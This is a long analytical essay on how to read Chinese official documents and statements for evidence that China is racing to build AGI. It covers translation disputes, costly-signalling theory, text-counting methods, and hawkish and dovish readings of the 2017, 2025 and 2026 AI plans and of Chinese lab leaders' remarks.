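An official English version can also help. In its English report of the same Politburo meeting, the state news agency Xinhua wrote "artificial general intelligence". This is evidence against the view that Beijing regards "AGI" as a mistranslation, and it is among the better evidence for Hannas and Chang. It is weaker evidence of what the Politburo meant, because Xinhua's translators may have used the standard English equivalent.

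When none of this settles the matter, it helps to check how the same writer or institution uses the term elsewhere. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence keeps the Chinese word order in its English name, yet Chan describes it as explicitly dedicated to achieving AGI, so "general" in a translated title doesn't prove a modest aim. According to Chan, the city of Beijing's 2023 measures suggest a more modest meaning, because they use the term while discussing ordinary support for computing, data and applications. He translates it as "General-Purpose AI" in their title. The Jamestown article translates a line from the same measures, 探索通用人工智能新路径, as "exploring new paths toward AGI". That line closely resembles the 2026 clause, and the article says that the measures link it to embodied and brain-inspired systems. City officials may therefore have used the term loosely in some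 passages and for something more ambitious in this one.

### Major, primary or premier

A less obvious disagreement is over how to translate the 2017 plan's goal for 2030, 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心. DigiChina translates it as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo translated the plan for the Foundation for Law and International Affairs. Their version, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), gives the goal as being "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world". Other English accounts use "premier" or "leading". The choice affects how ambitious the goal sounds, because a country can be a major centre alongside others, while "primary" and "premier" suggest that it comes first.

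The adjective in the goal is 主要 (*zhuyao*), which the plan uses to mean both "major" and "main". An earlier passage has 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", which plainly means several. In the goal of making AI the 主要动力 of economic transformation, both translations have "the main driving force". Chinese has no articles, so the goal could be "a major world centre" or "the world's main centre", and a translator into English has to choose. "Premier" is harder to defend because it adds a claim about quality that 主要 doesn't carry.

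The translation "a major centre" gives little support to a dovish reading, though. In the same sentence, the drafters said that Chinese AI theory, technology and applications should reach a "world-leading level", using 领先, the ordinary word for being ahead. They qualified it with 总体, "overall", which both translations omit. A few lines later, they wrote of occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology. The Chinese text expresses an ambition to lead in AI however 主要 is translated, but none of this language refers specifically to AGI.

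### What machine translation hides

Translation programs can hide ambiguities in a Chinese plan behind fluent English. The program has to add "a" or "the" before "major centre" and settle what 通用 describes, usually without showing the reader that there was a choice. It may also translate the same term differently in two documents, so that policy seems to have changed when only the English has. A program trained on recent text is also likely to give an old phrase its current meaning, a particular risk with the 2017 plan.

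Human translators create some of the same difficulties. DigiChina's version usually uses "common" for 通用 and often uses "general" for a different word, 共性, which refers to technologies that many industries share. Someone who searches the English for "general" will therefore find a box headed "Key General Technologies", which has nothing to do with AGI, and miss the disputed phrase.

Searching the Chinese text is better, and doesn't require knowing the language. A reader can copy the characters, find every occurrence and ask a competent translator about those sentences. But the search alone isn't enough. The 2017 plan also contains the string 超级智能, Chinese for "superintelligence", in the phrase 大规模超级智能计算支撑环境. There, 超级 means "super" and 智能计算 means "intelligent computing", so the drafters were asking for very large computing facilities. An automatic count of mentions of superintelligence in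 Chinese policy would wrongly include this phrase.

### One dialogue with two names

In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss "risks and benefits related to SI". Beijing called the same agreement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

In the American name for the dialogue, "super intelligence" means AI in general, though it sounds like it means machines far more capable than people. The Korea Times reports that Trump wants American documents to use the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) attributes the claim that Xi agreed to the term to the White House, while the summary above *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) states it as fact. The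 attribution matters because Beijing's own wording doesn't confirm the claim.

The Russian news agency Sputnik's Chinese report, *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), translates the American term as 超级智能. But in its account of the leaders' talks on 24 September, Xi speaks only of 人工智能, ordinary AI, as does Trump in Chinese translation. Xi says that the two sides can continue their AI dialogue and discuss AI's 风险和收益, "risks and benefits". The White House describes the subject in the same way, but says that the two countries "established" the dialogue, whereas Xi speaks of continuing one.

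Beijing was already using its own name for the talks in May, when Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman on the plan, months before the White House announced the new term. So Beijing probably kept that name in September more for continuity than as a rebuff. Still, it didn't adopt Trump's term in its own account, whatever Xi may have said in person.

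Neither the American name nor the Chinese one shows whether China's leaders now take superintelligence seriously or were willing to discuss it. Loss of control could come up under either name, and Xi did mention keeping AI under human control. But the new vocabulary will make later texts harder to interpret. If Chinese officials start writing 超级智能 to match American usage, the term could mean either ordinary AI or a system that surpasses people, so readers would need to check its meaning in each text.

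### How much would a settled translation settle?

A definition from the 2026 plan's drafters could change an analyst's estimate of whether China is racing for AGI. Suppose the analyst starts at even odds, and that a racing government would be twice as likely as one that isn't to tell planners to explore paths to human-level AI, but both would be equally likely to mention general-purpose AI. These ratios are invented. If the drafters defined the term as human-level AI, the analyst's estimate would rise to 67%, but it would stay at 50% if they defined it as general-purpose AI.

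The difference of 17 percentage points is useful, but it is much smaller than the gap between people who think AGI is central to Beijing's strategy and people who think Beijing isn't focused on it. Chan could accept "AGI" in every disputed passage and still argue that a few brief mentions don't amount to a race, while a hawk who accepted "general-purpose AI" could still point to the goal of world leadership, which doesn't depend on how the term is translated.

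A definition would be even less help in distinguishing the two kinds of racing. A government would use the same Chinese words for exploring paths to AGI whether it wanted AGI anyway or feared an American lead.

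## What an official statement reveals about intent

A correct translation shows what a Chinese official said, but not whether he meant it. A government that intends to race for advanced AI can say it seeks peaceful development so that its rivals relax, and a government that doesn't intend to race can say the same so that its rivals know the truth. It is therefore useful to ask what the speaker would lose if such a statement were false.

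### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative if the sender and the receiver want the same thing. If a Chinese official told American officials that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory in Shenzhen, they would have good reason to believe him, because neither government wants the agent loose. They would have much less reason to believe his assurances about who will lead in AI, since China may gain if the Americans underestimate it.

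In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices. Signals are statements and acts whose meaning rests on an understanding between the two sides, such as speeches and diplomatic notes. An honest government and a dishonest one can send the same signal. Indices are statements and acts that observers believe are hard to fake because they are closely tied to a government's abilities or intentions. A speech about restraint in AI is a signal, while a data centre's electricity use is an index of the computing inside it. Jervis warned that governments can manipulate indices too, once they know what observers are watching. If Beijing learned that foreign analysts judged its plans from satellite pictures of large data centres, it could spread the same chips over many small ones.

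In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon described two ways a government can make a signal costly enough to believe. It can tie its hands with a public commitment that brings humiliation or political damage only if broken. It can also sink costs by spending something upfront that it can't recover, such as by mobilizing troops.

A high price doesn't make a signal credible if an honest government and a dishonest one would pay the same. The signal separates them only when:

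cost to an honest sender < value of credibility < cost to a dishonest sender

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing would gain 10 units by convincing Washington that China isn't racing to build AGI, because the Americans would then relax their chip controls. A government with nothing to hide and one with a hidden AGI project would both give a speech saying so, since neither would lose anything by it. If it opened the largest Chinese data centres to foreign inspectors, the government with nothing to hide might lose 4 units from reduced secrecy, while the one with a hidden project might lose 15 because the inspectors would find it. Only the government with nothing to hide would let the inspectors in, so its agreement would be strong evidence. If the inspectors were so easy to fool that both governments lost only 4 units, both would agree and Washington would learn nothing.

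CSET's 2023 report *Decoding Intentions* applied these ideas to AI. It used Fearon's two kinds of cost and two more that Quek (2020) had added in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking the commitment | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset | Licensing and registration of algorithms, large testing facilities |
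| Instalment costs | In the future | Sustained verification, accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the outset, with a chance of recovering some later | More interpretable models, work on standards |

In Quek's experiments, a high cost of any kind could make a signal more credible, but a low cost did so only if it was reducible.

Several of CSET's examples would do little to distinguish a racing China from one that isn't. A racing government also needs to test its models and understand how they work, since a system that fails unpredictably is little use to it. Testing facilities and interpretable models would therefore require little extra work. Chinese regulators already make companies register many algorithms, but largely to control what citizens see and read, so the registry is mainly evidence of that concern. CSET itself cautions that not all signals are intentional.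 Accounting for chips looks more promising, because a government with a secret training run would have to leave thousands of them out of the count.

### Ding Xuexiang in Davos

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made his remark about "unrestrained international competition" at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top seven-man body, so the remark was almost certainly authorized.

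But Ding risked little by making the remark, so it is weak evidence of intent. Nobody in China is likely to punish the leadership for breaking a promise it made in Switzerland. He named no limit that anyone could check, and a country can compete very hard without being "unrestrained." He also had reason to reassure his audience of foreign executives and officials, because Beijing would like them to invest in China and oppose chip controls.

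Suppose there is an 80% chance that a racing government would have sent someone to say this, and a 90% chance that a government that wasn't racing would have. An analyst who started at even odds should then put the probability that China isn't racing at about 53%. ChinaTalk's Believer was right to discount the remark, but he would have been wrong to treat it as a sign of deceit, because an honest government would have said it too.

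Ding could have made the same point more credibly at home by ordering provincial governors not to fund AI data centres above a certain size. The order would have required them to give up projects they wanted, and they would have noticed if Beijing then built such centres itself.

### What slogans do besides persuade

The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) that propaganda can work even when few people believe it. A state that can fill every newspaper and classroom with its messages shows citizens how strong it is, and how little they would gain by resisting. Huang surveyed Chinese university students and found that those with more exposure to political education were more likely to think the government was strong at keeping order and less willing to take part in dissent, but were not more satisfied with the system of government.

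If Huang is right, constant repetition of a phrase is weak evidence that China's leaders believe it. State media could celebrate every Chinese AI model in order to display national strength, whatever the leaders think about AGI. (This goes beyond Huang's evidence, which concerned political education and not technology.)

Officials also take direction from slogans. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* describes an education ministry white paper as a signal to schools nationwide that the Party wants them to use AI tools, for purposes such as lightening teachers' workload and improving rural schools. Lawfare describes cities as competing to offer financial rewards for AI, including Beijing's 2026 vouchers for computing power. A mayor can therefore expect an AI project to help him at his next review without knowing what the Politburo thinks about AGI.

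Leaders who rely on slogans to move a large bureaucracy have a reason to overstate their ambitions at home. If they expect the provinces to deliver half of what they ask for, they'll ask for twice as much. But sometimes the provinces deliver too much. In July 2025 Xi complained that local officials kept proposing the same projects, in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked whether every province needed to develop these industries. Anyone who judged his wishes by the provinces' enthusiasm would have overestimated how much AI investment he wanted, or at least how widely he wanted it spread.

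Abroad, by contrast, a rising power's diplomats have reason to overstate its restraint, because the country benefits if others think it harmless while it is still catching up. Analysts will therefore lean hawkish if they read only what officials tell each other, and dovish if they read only speeches in Davos or Geneva. Averaging the two views won't help much, because the exaggerations may not be equal.

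A statement is better evidence of intent when it goes against the speaker's interest in front of the audience being addressed. Xi's complaint is a good example, since he was discouraging officials whose enthusiasm he usually needs. The national AI plan of 2017 deserves some weight for the same reason, because the State Council announced its hope of leading the world where every foreign government could read it. But the drafters may not have expected foreigners to react as strongly as they did.

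### Kang, Wong and Chan on what China wants

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, *International Security*, 2025) is the most discussed recent attempt to establish China's aims from official language. It covers territory and global power rather than AI, but its method, and most of the objections to that method, would also apply to a study of AI.

They set out to test the common view in Washington that China wants to dominate the world and expand its territory. They used 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. (A reader's comment at the Sinica Podcast, which interviewed the three authors, puts the number of speeches at over 300.) The texts came from *People's Daily*, *Qiushi* and the speeches of Xi and other senior officials, and the authors used software to track how the language changed over time. They concentrated on three phrases:

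- **斗争** (*douzheng*), "struggle", which can sound like a call to confront the United States, though Xi also uses it for the campaign against corruption.
- **东升西降**, "rise of the East, decline of the West".
- **无意取代美国**, "no intention to replace the United States".

Kang and colleagues conclude that China is a status quo power that cares most about the stability of its regime. They describe its aims as unambiguous, enduring and limited to borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. They argue that almost every major issue China cares about today dates back at least to the nineteenth century, so its aims haven't grown with its power. They recommend that Washington rely less on military deterrence and more on diplomacy and trade.

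*What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), a shorter version for *Foreign Affairs*, reports that the phrase about the East rising has appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles, although Western commentators quote it constantly. It treats the phrase as a description of how power is shifting, not a statement of what China wants, and says that Xi often follows it with an assurance that China doesn't intend to change or replace the United States. Xi mentioned the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, and the dominant theme was cooperation. Kang, Wong and Chan also closely read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, in Chinese and English, and found no wish for China to become a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

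One of their examples is weaker than they suggest. They cite Xi's speech for the Party's centenary in 2021 as a perfect opportunity to announce larger ambitions, and say he mentioned foreign policy only to restate China's opposition to aggressive actions overseas. But Xi also called for a "community with a shared future" for all humanity, and warned that foreigners who tried to bully China would run into a great wall of steel. He didn't claim hegemony in either passage, so their main point still holds, but the speech was more combative than they describe.

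### What the critics said

*Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) contains four letters challenging the article and a reply from its authors. One letter is by Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University. Another is by Rush Doshi, whose book *The Long Game* is one of the main statements of the view that Kang and colleagues attack. Doshi based his case on Party documents and leaders' memoirs, so both sides take Chinese texts seriously. Another article that cites *People's Daily* has its conclusion in its title, *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping’s Politics in Command* (2025).

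Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting mentions of "the United States" misses much of the hostility toward it, because Chinese officials usually attack the country through euphemisms. Typical substitutes are "certain countries", "hegemonism" and "Cold War mentality". In March 2023, Xi accused Western countries "led by the United States" of containing and suppressing China. Foreign reporters treated this as news partly because he rarely named the country he was criticizing.

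Selecting speeches by a country's name can greatly skew a count if the speaker tends to omit the name when criticizing that country. Suppose Xi gave 200 speeches about relations with the United States, half friendly and half critical, and named the country in 80 of the friendly ones but only 10 of the critical ones. A researcher who collected every speech containing the name would have 90, of which 89% were friendly, although the true share was 50%. Kang and colleagues have some protection against this in the 290 speeches they read closely, because a human reader recognizes a euphemism, but they have none in the 176 speeches.

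A low count is also hard to interpret. The phrase about the East rising could be rare in *People's Daily* because the leaders seldom think in those terms, or because they prefer to use it in private. Kang and colleagues found it in an internal speech from 2023. In early 2021, the *New York Times* reported on a county official who had told colleagues that Xi called the United States the biggest source of chaos in the world. That remark is unlikely to appear in Xi's published speeches.

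Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, made the broadest objection, that the data show "what China says it wants" and not what it wants. Kang and colleagues had conceded in the article that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric. But they answered that the words are at least what China wants its own people to believe, as the presence of the same messages in schoolbooks suggests. In Jervis's terms, they were treating schoolbooks as an index, because a government trying to mislead Washington wouldn't need to mislead Chinese schoolchildren. Gruffydd-Jones replied that what the leaders want people to believe is not the same as what they believe themselves. He is right, and Huang's survey adds another difficulty, since lessons can serve the state even if pupils don't believe them.

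One of the letters also separates goals from methods. Even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, it has acted more often and taken greater risks as its capabilities have grown. China's leadership, which has wanted to lead in AI since 2017, could likewise go from subsidizing the technology to racing to develop it without changing its official aims.

Denny Roy points out in *Asia Times* that Chinese officials never announce cyberattacks or plans to hold foreigners as political hostages, although both happen. So the absence of a stated intention doesn't prove that there is none. Roy infers China's aspirations from its conduct, including its military build-up, its partnership with Russia and its plan to lead the world in emerging technologies. But Scobell and He argue in *Half right, all wrong* that capabilities alone do not reveal intent, and that assuming they do leads analysts to plan for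 the worst case.

### Does peace rhetoric at home bind the leaders?

Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* defends the article more strongly than the remark about schoolbooks does. A government that teaches 1.4 billion people that their country is peaceful and doesn't seek hegemony makes it politically harder to visibly contradict this. If so, the leaders have limited what they can do later, and the rhetoric is a costly signal even if they began it cynically.

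The argument requires citizens to notice that their leaders have broken the promise, object to it, and be able to punish them. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, tests part of this with survey experiments that asked Chinese citizens to rate their government's handling of territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, so a Chinese leader can lose public approval by backing down. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Chinese leaders seem to be more constrained by specific statements than by general ones, and "peaceful development" is very general. The experiments also concerned leaders who talk tough and then do little. If a leader promised peace and then acted aggressively, citizens might be more likely to approve than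 to object.

The Party has also dropped positions it had promoted intensively. For most of 2022 state media defended the zero-Covid policy as the only responsible course, and in December the government abandoned it within weeks, under the same leaders. This is an imperfect test, because many citizens had come to hate the policy and wanted it to end. But it shows that a nationwide propaganda campaign won't necessarily stop the leaders from changing course.

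Officials can also keep the wording of a statement but change what it covers. In 2015, beside President Obama, Xi said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. China later put missiles there, and its officials called them necessary defences and denied that this was militarization.

For AI, the argument fails at an earlier step, because nothing in the slogans about peace and non-hegemony forbids building AGI. If China reached AGI first, its government could call this a triumph of peaceful development, and most citizens would see no contradiction. A statement would constrain the leaders only if it ruled something out, such as training any system above a stated size without outside inspection.

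Pekingnology is more convincing when it criticizes the many hawks who treat belligerent Chinese statements as true and peaceful ones as lies. An analyst should ask of both kinds how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if he had other intentions. A general's call for victory in AI before an audience of arms manufacturers is as weak a sign of intent as Ding's remark in Davos, because both were easy to say whatever the speaker intended.

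### Would a China with larger ambitions sound any different?

A reader of the Pekingnology article accepted its complaint about discarding half the evidence, but suspected that Chinese official language would look much the same whether or not China wanted to be a hegemon. The reader argued that hardly any country announces such an ambition before acting on it. Britain spoke of protecting its trade, and Imperial Japan promised its neighbours a "co-prosperity sphere" free of Western imperialism.

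How much the absence of hegemonic statements tells an analyst depends on how likely a China with hegemonic aims would be to state them. Suppose the analyst starts with a 50% probability that China has such aims, and that a China without them would voice them in official texts only 1% of the time, perhaps by mistake. If a China with such aims would voice them 5% of the time, finding no such statement should lower the analyst's probability to 49%. If it would voice them 40% of the time, the probability should fall to 38%. Kang and colleagues have some support for a higher figure, since American politicians of both parties speak openly about primacy. But the Chinese word for hegemony, 霸权, is a term of abuse that officials apply to other countries, and the preamble to China's constitution opposes hegemonism. A Chinese leader who wanted to dominate the world would almost certainly call it something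 else, so explicit statements of hegemonic intent are a poor thing to look for, and 5% is closer to the truth than 40%.

Chinese officials avoid saying that they want hegemony, but they are open about wanting to lead in technology, as the 2017 plan shows. If Beijing had also decided to get to AGI first, it might well have said so, if only to tell ministries and provinces where to put their money. The lack of a published AGI goal is therefore stronger evidence that China isn't racing than the lack of hegemonic language is that it doesn't want an empire.

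Official statements are less reliable evidence of intent because Beijing has learned to keep some ambitions quiet. In 2015 the State Council issued *Made in China 2025*, a plan to catch up in ten advanced industries. In 2018 the Trump administration made it a central grievance in the trade war. Chinese officials then largely stopped using the name, and the premier left it out of his annual report in March 2019, but the government went on supporting the same industries. Someone who counted mentions of the plan would have concluded that Beijing was giving it up. Chinese leaders watching the American debate about AGI have an obvious reason not to advertise a crash programme to build it.

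### What word counts can show

Counting words across a sample chosen in advance guards against quoting only the striking passages, but it can produce false matches, like the one for "superintelligence" in the 2017 plan. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a search can match characters from two adjacent words. The China Media Project describes a false match for 民主 (*minzhu*), "democracy", where 人民, "people", was followed by a word beginning with 主. Another match was genuine but misleading because it referred to China's "democratic parties", which the Communist Party strictly controls.

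Changes over time can also mislead. In 2025 Xi seemed to appear less often in state media, and some observers speculated that he was losing power. Lingua Sinica's *Xi Jinping* notes that its writers, who follow *People's Daily* headlines, had argued in July that it was too early to tell.

Word counts work better when the word has a stable function and the same organization produces all the texts. *The Use of So-Called as a Propaganda Device in China* tracks "so-called", which Xinhua's writers use to cast doubt on whatever comes next. Counting it can pick up hostility that a search for openly aggressive words would miss. Between 2003 and 2022, the agency ran 22,914 English articles containing "so-called" and 22,524 Chinese ones containing its equivalent, 所谓. Use rose sharply from 2018, the year the trade war began, and rivalry with the United States became a more common theme. This fits the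 idea that Beijing's language responds to American conduct, though the timing alone can't prove it.

China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. The increase is good evidence that AI has moved up the government's agenda, but poor evidence that China is racing to build AGI. ChatGPT appeared between the two plans, and any government that took the economy seriously would have written more about AI afterwards. A government that wanted better factories would have mentioned AI about as often as one racing for AGI.

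The mentions would be more informative if an analyst recorded what the AI is for in each one, which verb the drafters chose, and whether they gave anyone a task and a deadline. A bare count of 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) treats the clause about exploring paths to 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) the same as any clause about using AI on a production line. A plan that ordered ministries to concentrate chips and money on a few frontier laboratories would support the hawks' view, even if it mentioned AI only ten times.

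## The same AI documents read in opposite ways

Kyle Chan and the Jamestown Foundation quote many of the same Chinese texts but reach opposite conclusions about AGI. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation (2025) described the AGI race as a "contest between political systems", in which Beijing had combined frontier research and everyday deployment in one state-directed project. Four months later, Chan wrote that Beijing did not seem to care about the race to AGI. Both wrote before the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 and the strong Chinese models of that summer, so later events offer a modest test of each reading.

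### The 2017 plan's goal for 2030

The goal of making China the world's primary (or major) centre of AI innovation by 2030 is the last of three steps. In DigiChina's translation, China was first to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, then lead in some technologies by 2025. Each step had a target for the size of the core AI industry, from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030. The drafters wanted a "first-mover advantage" and praised the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings. They also wrote that the market should dominate and that companies should choose their own technical routes.

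A Jamestown Foundation article argues that the plan began a push for AGI, and cites Xi's remarks at a Politburo study session in October 2018 as evidence. Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI and called the technology a way to win the initiative in global competition. He didn't mention AGI, but the article says his approach "presupposed AGI ambitions."

Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, described it in DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) as a legacy of central planning rather than a moonshot. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate adds that Beijing was then most interested in facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. Beijing's "AI megaproject" split about $300 million among dozens of small research projects.

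If the hawks were right, the state should have moved money and scientists towards general systems after 2017, rather than spreading them across many uses as the doves would expect. The years before ChatGPT mostly fit the dovish account, with two notable exceptions in Beijing. In 2020 the city and the science ministry helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, released a model with 1.75 trillion parameters.

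By 2026 Chinese companies had some of the world's best open models, so China had arguably met the 2025 goal of leading in some technologies. But this is weak evidence of what the plan's drafters intended. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. DeepSeek, whose R1 model did most to change foreign opinion, was funded by its parent company, a hedge fund.

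### The AI+ policy of August 2025

The State Council told ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It wanted smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The document's opening is grander than these targets, with talk of reshaping how humanity works and lives (重塑人类生产生活范式) and of a revolutionary leap in productive forces.

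In an article, the Jamestown Foundation calls an economy that runs on agents and large models "applied AGI" and says the policy made this a benchmark of national modernization. It also refers to "AGI-linked targets" and "AGI-adjacent capabilities". But the targets concern how many people and firms use AI, not how capable it is, so China could reach 90% adoption with assistants no more capable than those on sale in 2025.

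Chan compares AI+ with the "Internet+" initiative of 2015, which encouraged every industry to go online. ChinaTalk's Skeptic had joked that an earlier version of the policy meant "AI + literally anything but AGI". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke point out that the government redoubled its promotion of adoption after Chinese models had matched Western ones. This is a better argument than the absence of the word "AGI", because Beijing had a good opportunity to announce a national push for AGI after those models appeared and didn't take it.

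The two sides also made somewhat different predictions. The Jamestown article predicted more prescriptive targets for computing, model capability and the use of agents, and later national programmes using large models to help run the economy and public services. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, took the penetration figures as signals to officials and companies about where to focus, which implies that provinces would copy the figures.

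In July 2026, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeated the 90% figure for 2030 and set a target of 250 billion yuan for the city's core "intelligent economy" industries. It also promised major breakthroughs in core technologies by 2030, but its summary of goals didn't specify what a model should be able to do. Both sides expected targets for agents, so only a target for capability, such as matching the best American model by a given year, would have favoured the hawks.

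Wide deployment might nevertheless help China towards AGI. CSET's study of Wuhan argues that exposing AI to real-world problems supports "China's march to general AI". According to Qian, many leading Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence requires a body that acts in the physical world and learns from the results. If they're right, factory robots are also gathering the experience that AGI needs.

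Qian found state-backed laboratories using AI+ to justify research of this kind. The Shanghai Innovation Institute framed one project around the policy's adoption targets, but the system fed its agents' experience back into training and, the institute says, discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Some scientists evidently want to use AI+ for such research, but the State Council may not have shared that purpose. Qian thinks the government's interest in robots probably has more to do with a shrinking workforce.

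### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

The disputed clause encourages exploring development paths for 通用人工智能, which in this document more likely means AGI than general-purpose AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which implicitly excludes the 2017 reference.

Qian supports the translation "AGI" by pointing to the next sentence, where the drafters discuss 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models). She reasonably infers that they regarded AGI as something separate. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to plan for both 通用大模型 and industry-specific models, and the Jamestown article concluded that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. If Qian is right about the vocabulary, the ministry meant ordinary large models rather than AGI, which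 weakens that part of the article's case.

Doves emphasize how short the clause is. Johanna Costigan says in DigiChina's forum on the plan that AGI features "modestly", and Qian notes that it doesn't appear in the executive summary. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* also notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, but infers that the drafters didn't understand how important AGI was, and still finds the clause concerning.

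Costigan describes the clause as the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI, but a box on brain science also calls for building a brain-inspired general intelligence system. "Build" is a stronger instruction than "explore", which slightly supports the hawkish reading. However, the same box also covers research on brain diseases, and the plan's separate list of frontier AI research covers chips, software, new model designs and interpretability.

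AGI's appearance in a national plan should have surprised Chan more than the Jamestown Foundation, since he had emphasized its absence only weeks earlier. It is less clear what officials have done since. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* praises Z.ai as the first listed firm in the world to focus on AGI foundation models. City officials are therefore happy to be associated with that aim, though they would probably also praise a local company for being the first in the world at something else.

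Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Beijing's vision for governing AI opposes a kind of AGI in which models train themselves and become superintelligent beyond human control. In practice, bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration would exercise that control. ChinaTalk's Believer had argued that anyone who worries about catastrophe from AGI must believe that AGI is possible. Beijing's position suggests that officials do take the possibility seriously, but they could do so without wanting to be the first to build it.

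Chan had named three changes that would make him reconsider: a rush to import American chips, central control of the country's computing power, and a turn from open to closed models. Chinese laboratory heads told the Center for China Analysis in summer 2026 that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. But Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. Adopting them would be a step towards the third change and so some evidence of a race, although a government might also restrict exports to protect a commercial lead.

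### What the laboratory heads say

Liang Wenfeng's statement that DeepSeek's destination is AGI is the most quoted, but other Chinese AI executives have stated similar ambitions. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Zhang Peng of Z.ai (then called Zhipu) said his company existed to find out what AGI ultimately is. In September 2025 Eddie Wu of Alibaba said AGI would be only a starting point, and AI would go on to become a superintelligence able to improve itself. Earlier that year he had given a commercial reason for wanting AGI. He said wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world.

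The Jamestown Foundation cites Wu's speech and the launch of DeepSeek's R1 as signs that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". It quotes Wu as calling AGI a certainty, but in the longer passage that Chan quotes, Wu says the industry now regards AGI as a certainty. He was describing the opinion of companies, so his speech is weak evidence of what the Party believes.

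Other evidence is needed to link the companies to the Party. The Jamestown article finds that link in the "new national system", in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards while companies such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products. ChinaTalk's Believer points out that Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's success. The Skeptic replies that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD. Liang's conversation with Li was supposedly about the government's annual report, which later promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers.

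Doves disagree about what the founders want. In February 2026 Chan took their statements at face value and found it puzzling that the government didn't share their interest. In a Brookings commentary the same year, he described Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than the American one. Others suspect the founders are promoting their companies. Qian notes that Zhang gave one of his AGI interviews just before his company went public. Liang is more believable because DeepSeek had no outside investors when he spoke in 2024, though he still needed to recruit engineers.

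The Skeptic also argued that investors didn't believe in AGI, because in early 2025 no major Chinese AI start-up, leaving aside DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion. But Fortune (2026) reports that by July 2026 Z.ai's market value had at times passed 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars (about $128 billion), although its revenue the year before was only $106 million. Investors may have been betting on coding tools rather than AGI, but the argument from low valuations no longer holds.

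Another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ended Z.ai's rise. Z.ai's shares fell 40% in the two days after K3's release. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) described K3 as apparently catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT. On the podcast ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said that Americans had thought they were pulling ahead, and that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had shattered the illusion.

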